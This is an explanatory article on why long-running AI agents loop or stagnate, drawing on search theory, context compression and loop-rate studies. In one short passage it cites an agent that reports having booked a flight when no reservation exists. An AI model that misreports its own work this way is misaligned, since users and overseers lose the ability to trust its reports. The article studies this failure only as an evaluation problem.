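# Why long-running AI agents get stuck in loops, and what search theory explains about it

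## What an AI agent is, and what it means for a search to be stuck

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, such as running a command or searching the web, and reading the result. Agents are used to fix software, gather evidence to answer questions and make programs run faster. A single task may take hundreds of steps, and agents often get stuck on long tasks. Some repeat an action whose result they already have, while others keep trying new things without getting closer to the goal.

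Computer scientists have known the same problem for decades from combinatorial search, the study of procedures that look for a good solution among too many possibilities to check one by one. They have precise terms for the ways a search can stall. Their main remedies are restarts (abandoning an attempt and beginning again) and tabu lists (forbidding recent moves for a while), and in some cases they can prove when a remedy helps. How much of this knowledge applies to agents depends on how closely an agent resembles a search procedure, and the resemblance is closer in some respects than in others.

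### Once round the agent cycle

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. It has no memory between calls and cannot run anything. When a model "calls a tool", it only writes a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the request. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes that usage has not settled. Some engineers use "harness" only for the part that runs the cycle of model and tool calls, and call the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding". Others use "harness" for everything except the model. The broader definition is better for studying stuck agents because it includes the choice of context, which is the text the model sees next.

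Suppose a web shop's program has twelve tests, and one fails because the program charges postage on an order of exactly 50 euros, which should ship free. A user asks an agent to fix it. The harness assembles a first context from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model outputs a request to run the tests. The harness runs them and appends the output to the context, showing eleven passes and one failure, with the expected and actual price. It sends the whole, longer context back to the model, which outputs a request to read the file that calculates postage. The harness appends the file's text. The model's third request changes "more than 50" to "50 or more", the fourth runs the tests again, and all twelve pass. The model then outputs a closing message with no tool request, and the run ends.

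Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle of context, action, observation and longer context in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Each new prompt repeats the old one unchanged and adds the latest call and its output at the end. The context therefore grows with every step, but the model can only take in a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) per call. A run with hundreds of tool calls can reach that limit. Past a set threshold, Codex compresses the record so far by replacing it with a shorter one, and the model no longer sees whatever the shorter record leaves out.

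A run can end before the model stops on its own. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of iterations, as commonly used to keep control.

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into its next action. The policy usually involves chance because the software picks each token at random, using probabilities from the model, so two runs from the same context can differ from the first step. The policy also depends on the agent's instructions, tools and way of handling memory, so the same model with the same trained weights can behave very differently if any of these change.

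The structure of this cycle is older than language models. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) traces it to the sense-plan-act cycle in robotics and to autonomic computing, an approach to building self-managing computer systems around a cycle of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing.

### Hill climbing among sixteen candidates

A search procedure needs candidates, a way of moving from one to another, and a score. Boolean satisfiability, a standard test problem for search methods, is a simple example. Each problem has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses such as "A or B or C". That clause is broken if A, B and C are all false, and satisfied otherwise. A candidate assigns true or false to every variable. The search moves between neighbours, which are candidates that differ in one variable. The score is the number of broken clauses, and a candidate that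 breaks none is a solution.

Hill climbing starts from some candidate, looks at its neighbours, moves to the best of them and repeats. Here the search moves downwards, because fewer broken clauses are better, so researchers in this area say "minimum" where others say "optimum". Frank, Cheeseman and Stutz, in *When Gravity Fails*, compare the search to a marble that rolls downhill and stops in a nearby valley, even if there is a deeper one over the ridge.

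Their paper includes a problem with four variables and fourteen clauses, small enough to follow by hand. Four digits represent each of its sixteen candidates, giving the values of A, B, C and D in that order, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The only solution is 1111.

The candidate 0000 breaks one clause, and each of its four neighbours breaks at least two. This makes 0000 a local optimum, meaning no single allowed change improves it, though a better candidate exists elsewhere. A hill climber that accepts only improvements gets stuck there.

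The candidates 1001, 1011 and 1101 also break one clause each, and single flips connect them. They form a plateau, a region in which all candidates score the same. No flip from 1001 improves the score, but two leave it unchanged, and these lead to 1011 and 1101, which are each one flip from the solution. By itself, 1001 also fits the definition of a local optimum, so Frank and colleagues classify flat regions rather than single candidates. They call a flat region a "local minimum" if all the candidates bordering it score worse, and a "bench" if at least one scores better. A search can leave a bench by accepting moves that keep the score the same, but it can leave a local minimum only by accepting moves that make the score worse.

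Some hill climbers must move at every step, even if every move makes the candidate worse. One is GSAT, the procedure Frank and colleagues used to explore these regions. From 0000 it can go to 0010, which breaks two clauses. The best neighbour of 0010 is 0000, so the next step leads back. A return to a candidate the search has already visited is called a cycle. If the procedure has no memory and makes no random choices, then once it returns to 0000 it will alternate between the two candidates forever.

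Stagnation, continued work without progress, needs no return at all. Take the path 0000, 0010, 1010, 1011, 1001, 1101. Each step flips one variable and no candidate comes up twice, yet the numbers of broken clauses are 1, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. After five moves the search has nothing better than what it started with. Yang and Cao (2026), in *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research*, work with a quantity that makes this visible. If r_i is the reward of the i-th candidate, with higher numbers better, the best result after n evaluations is

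R(n) = max r_i over all i ≤ n.

R(n) can rise or stay level but never fall, and stagnation appears as a long level stretch. How long the stretch must be is a matter of judgement. On the path above, flipping C next would reach the solution, but until then the curve would look as flat as in a run that will never reach it.

### Where an agent fits the description

| | Hill climbing on a satisfiability problem | An agent repairing a program |
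|---|---|---|
| State | The current setting of the variables | The context, plus the files and everything else its actions can change |
| Move | Flip one variable | Any tool call the model can write |
| Score | Number of broken clauses | Number of failing tests, a grader's mark, or the model's own verdict |
| Memory | None beyond the current setting | The context, until compression shortens it |
| Stopping rule | A solution, or a limit on flips | A closing message, or a limit on steps |

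Some agents match the middle column almost exactly. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested Autoresearch, a research agent that changes machine-learning code and keeps a change only if it strictly improves the measured result, which is hill climbing. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) describes research as a growing tree in which each experiment is a node with its code, its score and a link to the experiment it started from. The agent chooses which node to extend. Yang and Cao put four classical search methods around the same language model, which proposes one edit per call and uses no tools in between, so their set-up is closer to classical search than the web-shop agent is.

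For repeated states the match can be exact. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics…*, considers a model that always picks its most probable next token and sees only the last T tokens. There are finitely many contexts of that length, so one must eventually recur. The same context always yields the same next token, so the text then repeats forever, whatever the prompt was. The proof is sound, but its reach is limited. The small version of GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context limit of 1,024, so the number of possible contexts has more than 4,800 digits, and the argument gives no useful bound on when the cycle begins. The argument also assumes that the model receives no outside input. Once tool results arrive, it works only for the model and its surroundings taken together, and only if both are deterministic. And as long as the harness keeps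 the full history, the context gets longer at every step and never recurs.

Researchers therefore have to choose what counts as the "same state" for an agent. *TIDE* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents' runs, uses the state of the environment, such as the position on a board or the contents of a shopping basket. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the set of all observations the agent has received so far. Under this second definition, an action that returns an observation the agent has already seen leaves the state unchanged, even though the transcript has grown.

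Run lengths and cutoffs apply to agents without any such choice. The number of steps until success varies from run to run for both agents and randomised searches, and the mathematics of this variation does not depend on what a step consists of. GSAT draws a fresh random setting after a maximum number of flips per try, and a limit on an agent's iterations is the same device. *TIDE* plots the share of tasks solved within the first t turns, which is the curve a search theorist would want. However, that curve pools many tasks, and the decision about when to restart one task depends on how run lengths vary on that task.

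The comparison is looser in other respects. A candidate with four variables has four neighbours, so anyone can confirm that 0000 is a local optimum by checking them all. An agent has no fixed set of neighbours, because its next action may change one character, rewrite the file or install a different library. Nobody can list all these actions and confirm that none of them helps, so calling an agent's current state a local optimum means at most that it can't be improved by the changes this model tends to propose in this context.

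Those proposals come from a trained model. Yang and Cao point out that in older search, people designed the rule that generated moves. They leave it to experiment whether the classical ranking of search methods still holds when a model generates them. A model's proposal can be far better than a blind flip, since the model can read an error message and go directly to the faulty line. The model also has habits from training that no designer chose. The programmer Simon Willison calls coding agents "brute force tools for finding solutions to coding problems", which describes the search part of their work but omits how selective their guesses are.

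An agent's score can also be less reliable. The count of broken clauses comes from outside the procedure and is always right, and the count of failing tests comes fairly close to that. On many other tasks, the only running score is what the model writes about its own work, which can be wrong. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. An agent that uses such announcements to guide its work can appear to make steady progress while R(n), measured properly, stays flat.

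Finally, an agent's actions change the world. In classical search, flipping a variable back fully undoes the change. Bolin notes that Codex's tool calls can modify the user's machine, and for a coding agent those modifications are often the main product. If an agent has overwritten a file or sent a message, starting a fresh context does not undo it. A harness can recover part of the ability to undo steps by saving the code at every step, as the tree in *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* does, but this does not reverse actions outside the code, such as sending an email.

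### Repeated text, repeated actions, and work without progress

Engineers and researchers use "looping" for several different problems. The oldest in language models is the text loop, in which a model writes the same phrase or sentence again and again within one response, even without tools or a task. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (2020) studies it through a simplified model that predicts each word from the previous word alone, and Pakniyat's proof is about the same problem. A related symptom can spread over many turns. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint exercise in testing agents, uses the term "stagnant reasoning" when the wording of two consecutive reasoning steps overlaps by more than 75%. One agent in that exercise kept repeating that it was giving up but did not stop.

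An agent may repeat actions even when each of its responses reads well. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines step t as a looping action if its tool call a_t and the observation o_t that the call returns both match those of an earlier step, ignoring differences in formatting. In the paper's example, an agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid, using one tool to find the next unvisited server and another to mark a server as visited. The agent searched three times without marking anything and got the same coordinates each time, so the second and third searches were looping actions. If an agent checked three times whether a long computation had finished and got a different answer each time, those checks would not be a loop.

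That definition is easy to apply and needs no knowledge of the task, but it can count a useful step as a loop. Suppose the web-shop agent edits the postage file, runs the tests and gets exactly the same failure message as before. The second test run counts as a looping action because its call and observation both match an earlier step, even though the agent learned from it that the edit had not worked. *TIDE* would not count it, because the edit to the file put the environment in a new state. *TIDE* also treats a return to an earlier state as a cycle, and counts a loop only when the agent immediately repeats the same cycle, since an agent may back out of a dead end to try another way. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* considers only the call, and requires the same call with the same arguments on at least three consecutive turns. An agent that alternates between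 two useless calls is not looping under that rule, but is under the one from Chen and colleagues. Loop rates from these works therefore can't be compared without checking how each one defines a loop.

An agent can also do something different at every step and get nowhere. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* includes some of these cases in its term "action loops", which covers any small set of actions that an agent keeps choosing without improving the state of the task. Keeping "loop" for repetition and "stagnation" for lack of progress is clearer, because either can occur without the other. An agent may repeat a call once and then finish the job. In the *TIDE* data on FrozenLake, a game of finding a path across a grid, runs with many loops tended to do badly, but some tasks with few loops also went badly. Zou and colleagues saw Autoresearch stall on tasks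 where most changes to the code failed to improve the result. Every one of those changes can be new, in which case a rule against repeating actions would not block any of them.

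## How often agents repeat actions, and what a shortened history does

Chen and colleagues published the most detailed measurements of looping in October 2026. A looping action is a call that repeats an earlier one and returns the same observation. The loop rate is the percentage of runs with at least one looping action, so a long run counts as looping even if it wastes only one call.

### Loop rates with a full and a compressed history

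Most of the data come from CodeGym, a benchmark that turns programming problems into interactive tasks. The agent works through a task by calling the functions the task provides, then submits an answer for the benchmark to check. Chen and colleagues limited each run to 30 turns. Their main agent used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and always took the most probable next token.

With its full history in the context, this agent looped in 29.0% of runs. The researchers then had the harness compress the history whenever it grew past about 4,096 tokens. The harness kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and replaced everything in between with a summary written by the model. The loop rate rose to 57.3%. It was lower (51.0%) with a limit of 8,192 tokens and higher (64.7%) with a limit of 2,048.

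The table gives the results for this and other models on CodeGym. The failure rates are for runs under compression, and dashes mark missing figures.

| Model | Loop rate, full history | Loop rate, compression on | Looping runs that failed | Loop-free runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% | – | – |
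| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% | 51.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% | 47.6% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | – | – | 41.4% | 12.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B is an exception, since it looped about as often with its full history as with a summary. It may have made little use of its history, but Chen and colleagues tested the use of history only with Qwen3-8B.

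The Gemini loop rates cover all 300 test tasks, including many that ended before the history was long enough to compress. Chen and colleagues also report that compression made Gemini 3.1 Pro loop 2.9 times as often, but that figure compares all full-history runs with only the compressed runs in which the harness wrote a summary. Those runs are longer, and longer runs loop more often even without compression. When both conditions are compared on the same 139 tasks, the loop rate is 33.1% with the full history and 61.9% with compression, or 1.9 times as high.

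Looping also becomes more common as a run goes on. When Qwen3-8B had its full history, looping actions made up 2.3% of its first five steps and 13.9% of steps 16 to 20. When its history was compressed, the share rose from 4.1% to 42.8%. Part of the rise may be a selection effect, because agents that solve their tasks quickly finish before step 16.

The rates vary widely by task. Qwen3-8B looped on 22.4% of the questions in BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research. It looped in 55.2% of runs in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and in 96.5% of runs in ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments. The two games use their own rules for detecting repeats, so their rates are not strictly comparable with the CodeGym rates.

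### Whether loops cause failure

In all six models with failure data, looping runs failed more often than loop-free ones. The gap was widest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed in 48% of looping runs and 12% of loop-free runs. On average, 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of the others.

Loops and failures are correlated, but hard tasks may cause both. A hard task takes more steps, and each extra step is another chance to repeat something. Qwen3-8B's looping runs averaged 10.5 more actions than its loop-free runs but only 6.5 looping actions, so the loops alone don't account for the extra length.

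Chen and colleagues also counted repeated calls that returned a new observation, such as a second look at a file that has since changed. These are not loops. Yet with the full history, the odds of failure were 2.00 times as high in tasks that contained such a call as in tasks that did not, compared with 1.62 times for true loops. New information seems unlikely to cause failure, so repeated calls of either kind are probably partly a sign of a long and difficult task. Near-duplicate calls, which include calls with slightly changed arguments, were more common in tasks that the agent solved.

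Reducing loops directly is a better test. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to avoid loops, its loop rate under compression fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. Similar training raised success by about seven percentage points in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Loops therefore seem to prevent some successes in the two larger models but mostly waste time in the smallest. This isn't conclusive, because the training may have changed more than the tendency to loop.

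### Repeated calls in security tests, and the newest models

The joint government testing exercise described earlier (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*) measured how often agents repeated actions on cybersecurity puzzles, in which the agent has to find a secret string hidden in a computer system. The exercise tested two open-source models, labelled E and F, with ten attempts per puzzle. Model E made the same call with the same arguments at least three times in a row in 28.9% of its attempts, and Model F did so in 12.4%.

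This rule doesn't count a single repeat, so it misses many of the loops in the CodeGym data. It also ignores what each call returns, so it can count useful steps as repetition. In the report's example, an agent types "HEAD NORTH" three times. If that command moves a figure across a map, all three calls could be useful.

Model E also kept going for too long. It used its whole budget of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on the harder set of puzzles, and doubling the budget to 5 million barely improved its success rate. Seah and colleagues conclude that the budget was not limiting its performance.

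None of these models is among the strongest in late 2026. A search found no loop rates for newer ones, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, though their developers may have published some. Indirect evidence suggests that GPT-6 Astra wastes few actions on at least some tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels in a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose goals a player has to work out. It is therefore unlikely to have looped often in those games, but it may still do so over hundreds of steps of software work.

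Recent models also have trouble with compression. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) tested MiniMax-M3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps such as email. With smaller context limits, the agents took extra steps, apparently to recover information lost in the summaries. They could still solve most of the same tasks, but less reliably from one attempt to the next. A small number of compressions caused most of the harm.

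### Why forgetting permits cycles

A hill climber without memory or random choices cycles forever once it returns to an earlier candidate. So does an agent with a deterministic policy and deterministic tools if its whole state recurs, including its context, the files and anything else the tools can reach. If the agent keeps its full history, its state can't recur because the context keeps growing. The model may still repeat a call that is already in its context, but an endless cycle is no longer guaranteed.

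If the harness shortens the history, the whole state can recur. For example, the web-shop agent's harness might show the model only the task and the latest call with its result. The tests fail, so the model reads the postage file, then runs the tests again before changing anything. They fail with the same message, so the context is exactly what it was two steps earlier. A model that always makes the same choice in the same context will read the file again and never edit it.

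The argument is exact if the harness keeps a fixed number of recent steps, the policy is deterministic and the tools always respond the same way. It is less exact if the harness summarizes the history, because the wording of a summary usually changes with each compression, so the same context rarely comes back word for word. The agent can still repeat itself, however, if the new context differs from the old one only in ways that do not affect the model's choice.

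Chen and colleagues prove a weaker result that also covers summaries and random choice. Compression can turn two different histories into the same context, even if the agent has already made a certain call in one of them and not in the other. The agent then can't tell whether that call would be a repeat. Let δ be the smallest probability, over all the contexts and actions that can arise after the first compression, that the action is a repeat. If W is the number of actions the agent takes after that point, leaving out calls that only look at the task or submit an answer, it makes at least δ times W looping actions on average. To keep the average number of looping actions at or below ε, it must satisfy

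E[W] ≤ ε/δ,

where E[W] is the average of W. If at least one action in ten is a repeat and the agent may make only half a looping action per run on average, it can take at most five actions. An agent that cannot tell repeats from new actions can loop less only by doing less. For this reason, a low loop rate means little unless the number of steps is also known.

Randomness can break an exact cycle, because an agent that returns to an old state may choose a different action. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, showed how much this can help an agent without memory. In their example, the agent has two actions and cannot tell the world's two states apart. In each state, one action earns a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action earns −R and leaves the agent where it is.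 The action that earns R in one state earns −R in the other.

An agent that follows a fixed rule and has no memory must always choose the same action, because everything looks the same to it. At best it earns R once and then loses R at every later step. An agent that tosses a coin at each step breaks even on average. Singh and colleagues compare such policies by adding up their rewards, after multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is below 1. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the best fixed rule earns −8 and the coin-tossing agent averages 0.

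Alternating between the two actions does better still. After at most one loss, the agent earns R at every step, for a total of at least 8, compared with 10 for an agent that can see which state it is in. But to alternate, the agent needs enough memory to track whether the current step is odd or even. In this example, remembering that one fact makes up for nearly all of what the agent has forgotten, much more than choosing at random does.

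In language-model agents, the effect of randomness is less clear. When Chen and colleagues let Qwen3-8B choose its tokens with some randomness under compression, its loop rate rose from 57.3% to 63.3% and its success rate rose from 25.1% to 29.3%. With one run on each of 300 tasks, the difference in success rate could be chance. The higher loop rate does not contradict the 1994 result, which is about reward, because a random agent can repeat a call, count as looping and still leave the loop a few steps later.

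More randomness can also do harm. In the joint testing exercise, Model E made about 142% more distinct tool calls at the highest randomness setting than at the lowest, but its average score on the easier puzzles fell by about 39%. The coin in the 1994 example chooses between two actions, one of which is always right, but a language model that picks less probable tokens may produce a wrong command.

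### What happens when the record of a call disappears

If forgetting causes loops, removing the record of a call should make the agent repeat it. Chen and colleagues tested this with 300 compressed histories from 253 CodeGym tasks, each of which stopped just before Qwen3-8B chose its next action. They made two versions of each history, one with the latest call and its observation and one without, and sampled the model's next action eight times from each version. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the history included it and in 48.8% when it didn't.

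The second figure makes sense because, without the record of a call, the context is close to the one in which the model first chose it, so the model is likely to choose it again. This is a weaker form of the argument about recurring states. The model does not repeat the call every time, partly because the experiment sampled its actions at random.

In further experiments at 150 points where the agent had looped, the model repeated the call less often when the context contained a record of it, and the wording of the record hardly mattered. The model repeated the call in 15.3% of samples with the original record, 17.6% with a one-line statement of the call and its result, and 43.3% with no record.

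In another set of 150 points where the agent looped, the model repeated a call in 4.9% of samples taken immediately after making it. At the point where the agent had looped, the model repeated the call in 16.5% of samples, even with the whole history in the context. The record of the call did less to prevent a repeat as more text built up after it.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, found similar effects with a different model and kind of task. They ran MiniMax-M3 on AppWorld and stopped it at 590 points where the harness was about to compress the history. From each point, they restored the apps to the same state and let the agent continue for up to five actions, several times with the recent history intact and several times with the summary. Only the context given to the agent differed, so the comparison shows the effect of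 compression.

In the first action after compression, agents with the summary made about 11 more blocked or failed calls and about 3 more exact repeats of earlier calls per 100 continuations. The number of extra repeats grew at the second action, and the effect was still there at the fifth. The agents seem to have first run into errors because they had lost track of where they were, and then gone back to collect information they had already seen.

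In a separate experiment, Min and colleagues measured how much the agent's choice of next call changed when it had a shortened history instead of the full one, on a scale from 0 (identical behaviour) to 1 (no overlap). The difference was 0.149 when the harness kept the most recent part of the history word for word, 0.233 when it merged that part into the summary, and 0.289 when it left that part out. By this measure, the summary preserved only about two-fifths of the original text's influence.

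Summaries also made the agent less likely to stop when it had finished. At the point where a run had ended, the agent stopped in 66.6% of samples with the full history, but in only 44.6% with a summary under the tightest limit. An agent that carries on after finishing has nothing useful left to do, so it may well repeat calls.

Forgetting is still only part of the cause. When the history was compressed, 57.3% of CodeGym runs looped. In 32.1% of all compressed runs, the agent repeated only calls that the harness had already summarised. In another 25.2%, it repeated at least one call that was still in its context word for word. This second share is close to the 29.0% loop rate with the full history, so compression seems to add loops to those that occur anyway.

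Even a small chance of repetition adds up over a run. As a rough illustration, suppose the agent had a 3.3% chance of repeating a call at each step, independently of the other steps. Over twelve steps, about the average length of a full-history run, it would have a 33% chance of repeating at least one call.

A missing record of past actions does not fully explain the looping. When Chen and colleagues added an explicit list of the agent's past actions to the summary, 62.7% of runs looped, slightly more than with the ordinary summary. Letting the harness retrieve older steps from a store lowered the rate to 42.7%. The lowest rate among these methods, 37.0%, came from dropping older turns, but that method shortened the history in only 44% of runs. Both rates are still well above the 29.0% with the full history. When the harness blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier result with a warning,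 the agent still attempted a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks.

### Cycles without a limit in the harness

A run can also continue indefinitely if the harness's code has no effective limit on the number of turns. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, call this fault an "infinite agentic loop". It differs from a loop of repeated actions because the agent may do something new each time.

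One example comes from a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. Its code calls the model in a loop that ends only when the model returns a tool call or some text. If the response is empty, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the history and calls the model again. The code doesn't limit the number of attempts, so a model that kept returning empty responses would keep the program running, and each call would cost more as the history grew.

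Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a program that looks for such faults in an agent's source code without running it. It first lists the places where the code can repeat something, call a model or tool, add to the history, or stop. Many of the repetitions are not written as loops in the code. In some agent frameworks, the developer only declares which step follows which, and the framework does the repeating. IAL-Scan therefore includes descriptions of how eight common frameworks behave.

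From this information it builds a graph of which steps can lead to which, and searches for cycles, or groups of steps that lead back to one another. It keeps a cycle if an agent can reach it and each round calls a model or tool or lengthens the history. Then it checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a limit, since the model may never produce that output. A limit on an inner agent does not count either if the outer code can keep restarting that agent. Finally, a language model discards candidates that look harmless.

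The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python projects from GitHub. Code analysis found 340 candidates, and the language model narrowed them to 74. Two of the researchers then read the code for each and confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects, about 0.7% of the total. The most common fault was a retry without a limit, for example when a program keeps asking the model for a plan until it gets one in the right format.

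The true number of faults is higher, because a check of alerts from two other methods found seven that IAL-Scan had missed. IAL-Scan's results also vary with the language model's judgement. In two repeat runs, it found 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed faults. The researchers confirmed the faults by reading code, so they identified where a run could continue without end but did not measure how often this has happened.

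A turn limit fixes this kind of fault, but an agent can still repeat itself before reaching the limit. Every run in the CodeGym experiments was limited to 30 turns, and Qwen3-8B still looped in more than half of its runs with a compressed history.

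## Why a language model chooses the same action again

Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of its CodeGym runs even with its full history in the context, so forgetting can't be the only cause. Part of the cause must be how a model chooses its next action from its context.

Greedy decoding always picks the token to which the model gives the highest probability. The alternative is to pick at random, with a setting called temperature that controls how strongly the pick favours the most probable tokens. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and values close to 0 give nearly the same choices as greedy decoding.

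Most research on the causes of repetition is about text loops in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The models in these experiments used no tools, so the repetition came entirely from the model and its own earlier text. Experiments with agents support some of these causes, but others apply to tool calls only by analogy.

### Hard steps lose probability to easy ones

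In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open reasoning models problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 words or word pieces at least 20 times.

All nine models looped under greedy decoding. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses and OpenThinker3-7B in 10%. Both are distilled models, which learned from reasoning written by a larger "teacher" model, QwQ-32B. The teacher looped in only 4% of its responses. A distilled model that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in learning. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more often on harder problems, in 51% of its responses to the hardest third and 13% of its responses to the easiest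 third.

To explain this, they consider a point where the teacher sometimes makes progress and sometimes repeats earlier work. The step that makes progress, such as the next line of a proof, is hard to learn because it differs from problem to problem. Restating a known fact is easy to learn because it fits almost anywhere.

Their Proposition 3.1 makes this exact. Suppose there are n equally common kinds of context and n hard actions, one for each kind. In a context of kind i, the teacher takes hard action i with probability 1 − p. With probability p it takes the easy action, which is the same in every context. The student can't tell the kinds of context apart, so it must use the same probabilities in all of them: q_0 for the easy action and q_1 to q_n for the hard ones. Training maximises the average log-probability that the student gives to the teacher's choices, which is

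p log q_0 + ((1 − p)/n) (log q_1 + … + log q_n).

This is highest when each probability equals the action's overall frequency in the training data. The easy action has frequency p, so q_0 = p. Each hard action appears in only one of the n kinds of context, so its probability is (1 − p)/n.

If p = 0.3 and n = 4, the teacher makes progress with probability 0.7, so greedy decoding with the teacher's probabilities would always make progress. The student gives the easy action 0.3 and each hard action 0.7/4 = 0.175, so greedy decoding with the student's probabilities always picks the easy action, even though the four hard actions have a combined probability of 0.7. This happens whenever there are three or more hard actions, since with only two, each would get 0.35. If the easy action leads back to the same decision, the student repeats it indefinitely.

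The result is exact only for a student that can't distinguish the contexts at all. Real models can usually distinguish them to some extent, which weakens the effect. A similar imbalance may exist in tool use. For the web-shop agent, running the tests again is reasonable in almost any context, while the right edit is different for every bug.

Pipis and colleagues tested the idea on a small artificial task. Each problem is a star-shaped graph in which a start node leads to a central root node, and five separate paths lead out from the root, one of them to the goal. The training examples describe the graph and then give a walk from start to goal. At each node, the walk moves one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. The only hard decision is at the root, since every other node has a single way forward. A model that can't identify the right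 path should give each path a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14, less than the 0.3 for jumping back.

They trained a model with about 85 million parameters on these walks. Under greedy decoding it often went back and forth between the start and the root, and it reached the goal in only 5.48% of problems. Choosing a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. When the researchers shortened the paths, the model learned to pick the right one, the looping disappeared and accuracy was nearly perfect. The jump back to the start was just as easy in both versions, so the difficulty of the right step made the difference. (These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which the researchers retrained their small models after a reader found a fault in the training code.)

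One trace from a real model fits this account. On a problem about sorting letters into pairs, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating that the two letters of each word are in alphabetical order. The researchers went back to the point just before the final loop and sampled 50 continuations from this student model and 50 from its teacher, at temperature 0.7. GPT-5, acting as judge, found a key insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's.

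Some evidence also comes from agents, in the work described earlier in which Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to avoid loops. They took 250 points at which the untrained model had looped and had the trained and untrained versions each choose one action by greedy decoding. Training cut the share of repeats from 15.6% to 6.0%, but the action that had originally broken the loop became no more common (20.8% before training and 19.2% after). The share of cases in which the model declared the task finished rose from 3.6% to 24.0%. The model seems to have replaced one easy action with another, which may be why its loop rate fell so far while its success rate hardly rose.

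### Errors that persist from one visit to the next

Text loops can also arise when no single step is hard. In a second version of the star-graph task, each training walk follows one of the five paths, chosen at random, to its end. If the goal isn't there, the walk returns to the start and chooses again from all five. A model that learned this perfectly would give each path a probability of 0.2 at every visit to the start.

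The trained model came close to this, but it slightly preferred some paths, and its preferences hardly changed between visits. Greedy decoding turned a slight preference into a fixed choice. The model kept taking the same one or two paths, visiting its most frequent path 11.84 times on average, and reached the goal in only 44.43% of problems.

The same path was the favourite at two visits in a row 80.46% of the time. If the errors had been independent at each visit, this would have happened only about a fifth of the time. The favourite would have changed at random, and greedy decoding would have worked much like a random search.

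The model's second most likely choice also stayed the same 60.29% of the time. Greedy decoding takes only the most likely choice, so copying from the path the model had just written may not fully explain the repetition. Pipis and colleagues conclude that the model's preferences come partly from what it has learned.

They saw similar behaviour when OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count the eight-digit numbers divisible by 22 that use each digit from 1 to 8 once. The model made a mistake, ran into a contradiction and started again, then made the same mistake about five more times. Unlike the model that kept restating a fact about letters, it made some progress on each attempt before repeating the error.

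A small change to the training data removed the greedy loops in the artificial task. In the training walks, the researchers lowered the probability of taking each already-tried path by 0.1. The model trained on these walks never revisited a path under greedy decoding and solved every problem.

### Why a higher temperature reduces looping without curing the cause

Random choice gives the model a chance to leave a loop, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. The example with p = 0.3 shows this limit. Only one of its four hard actions is right in any given context. The table shows how the student's probabilities change with temperature.

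| Temperature | Easy action | Right hard action | Three wrong hard actions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.175 | 0.525 |
| Extremely high | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

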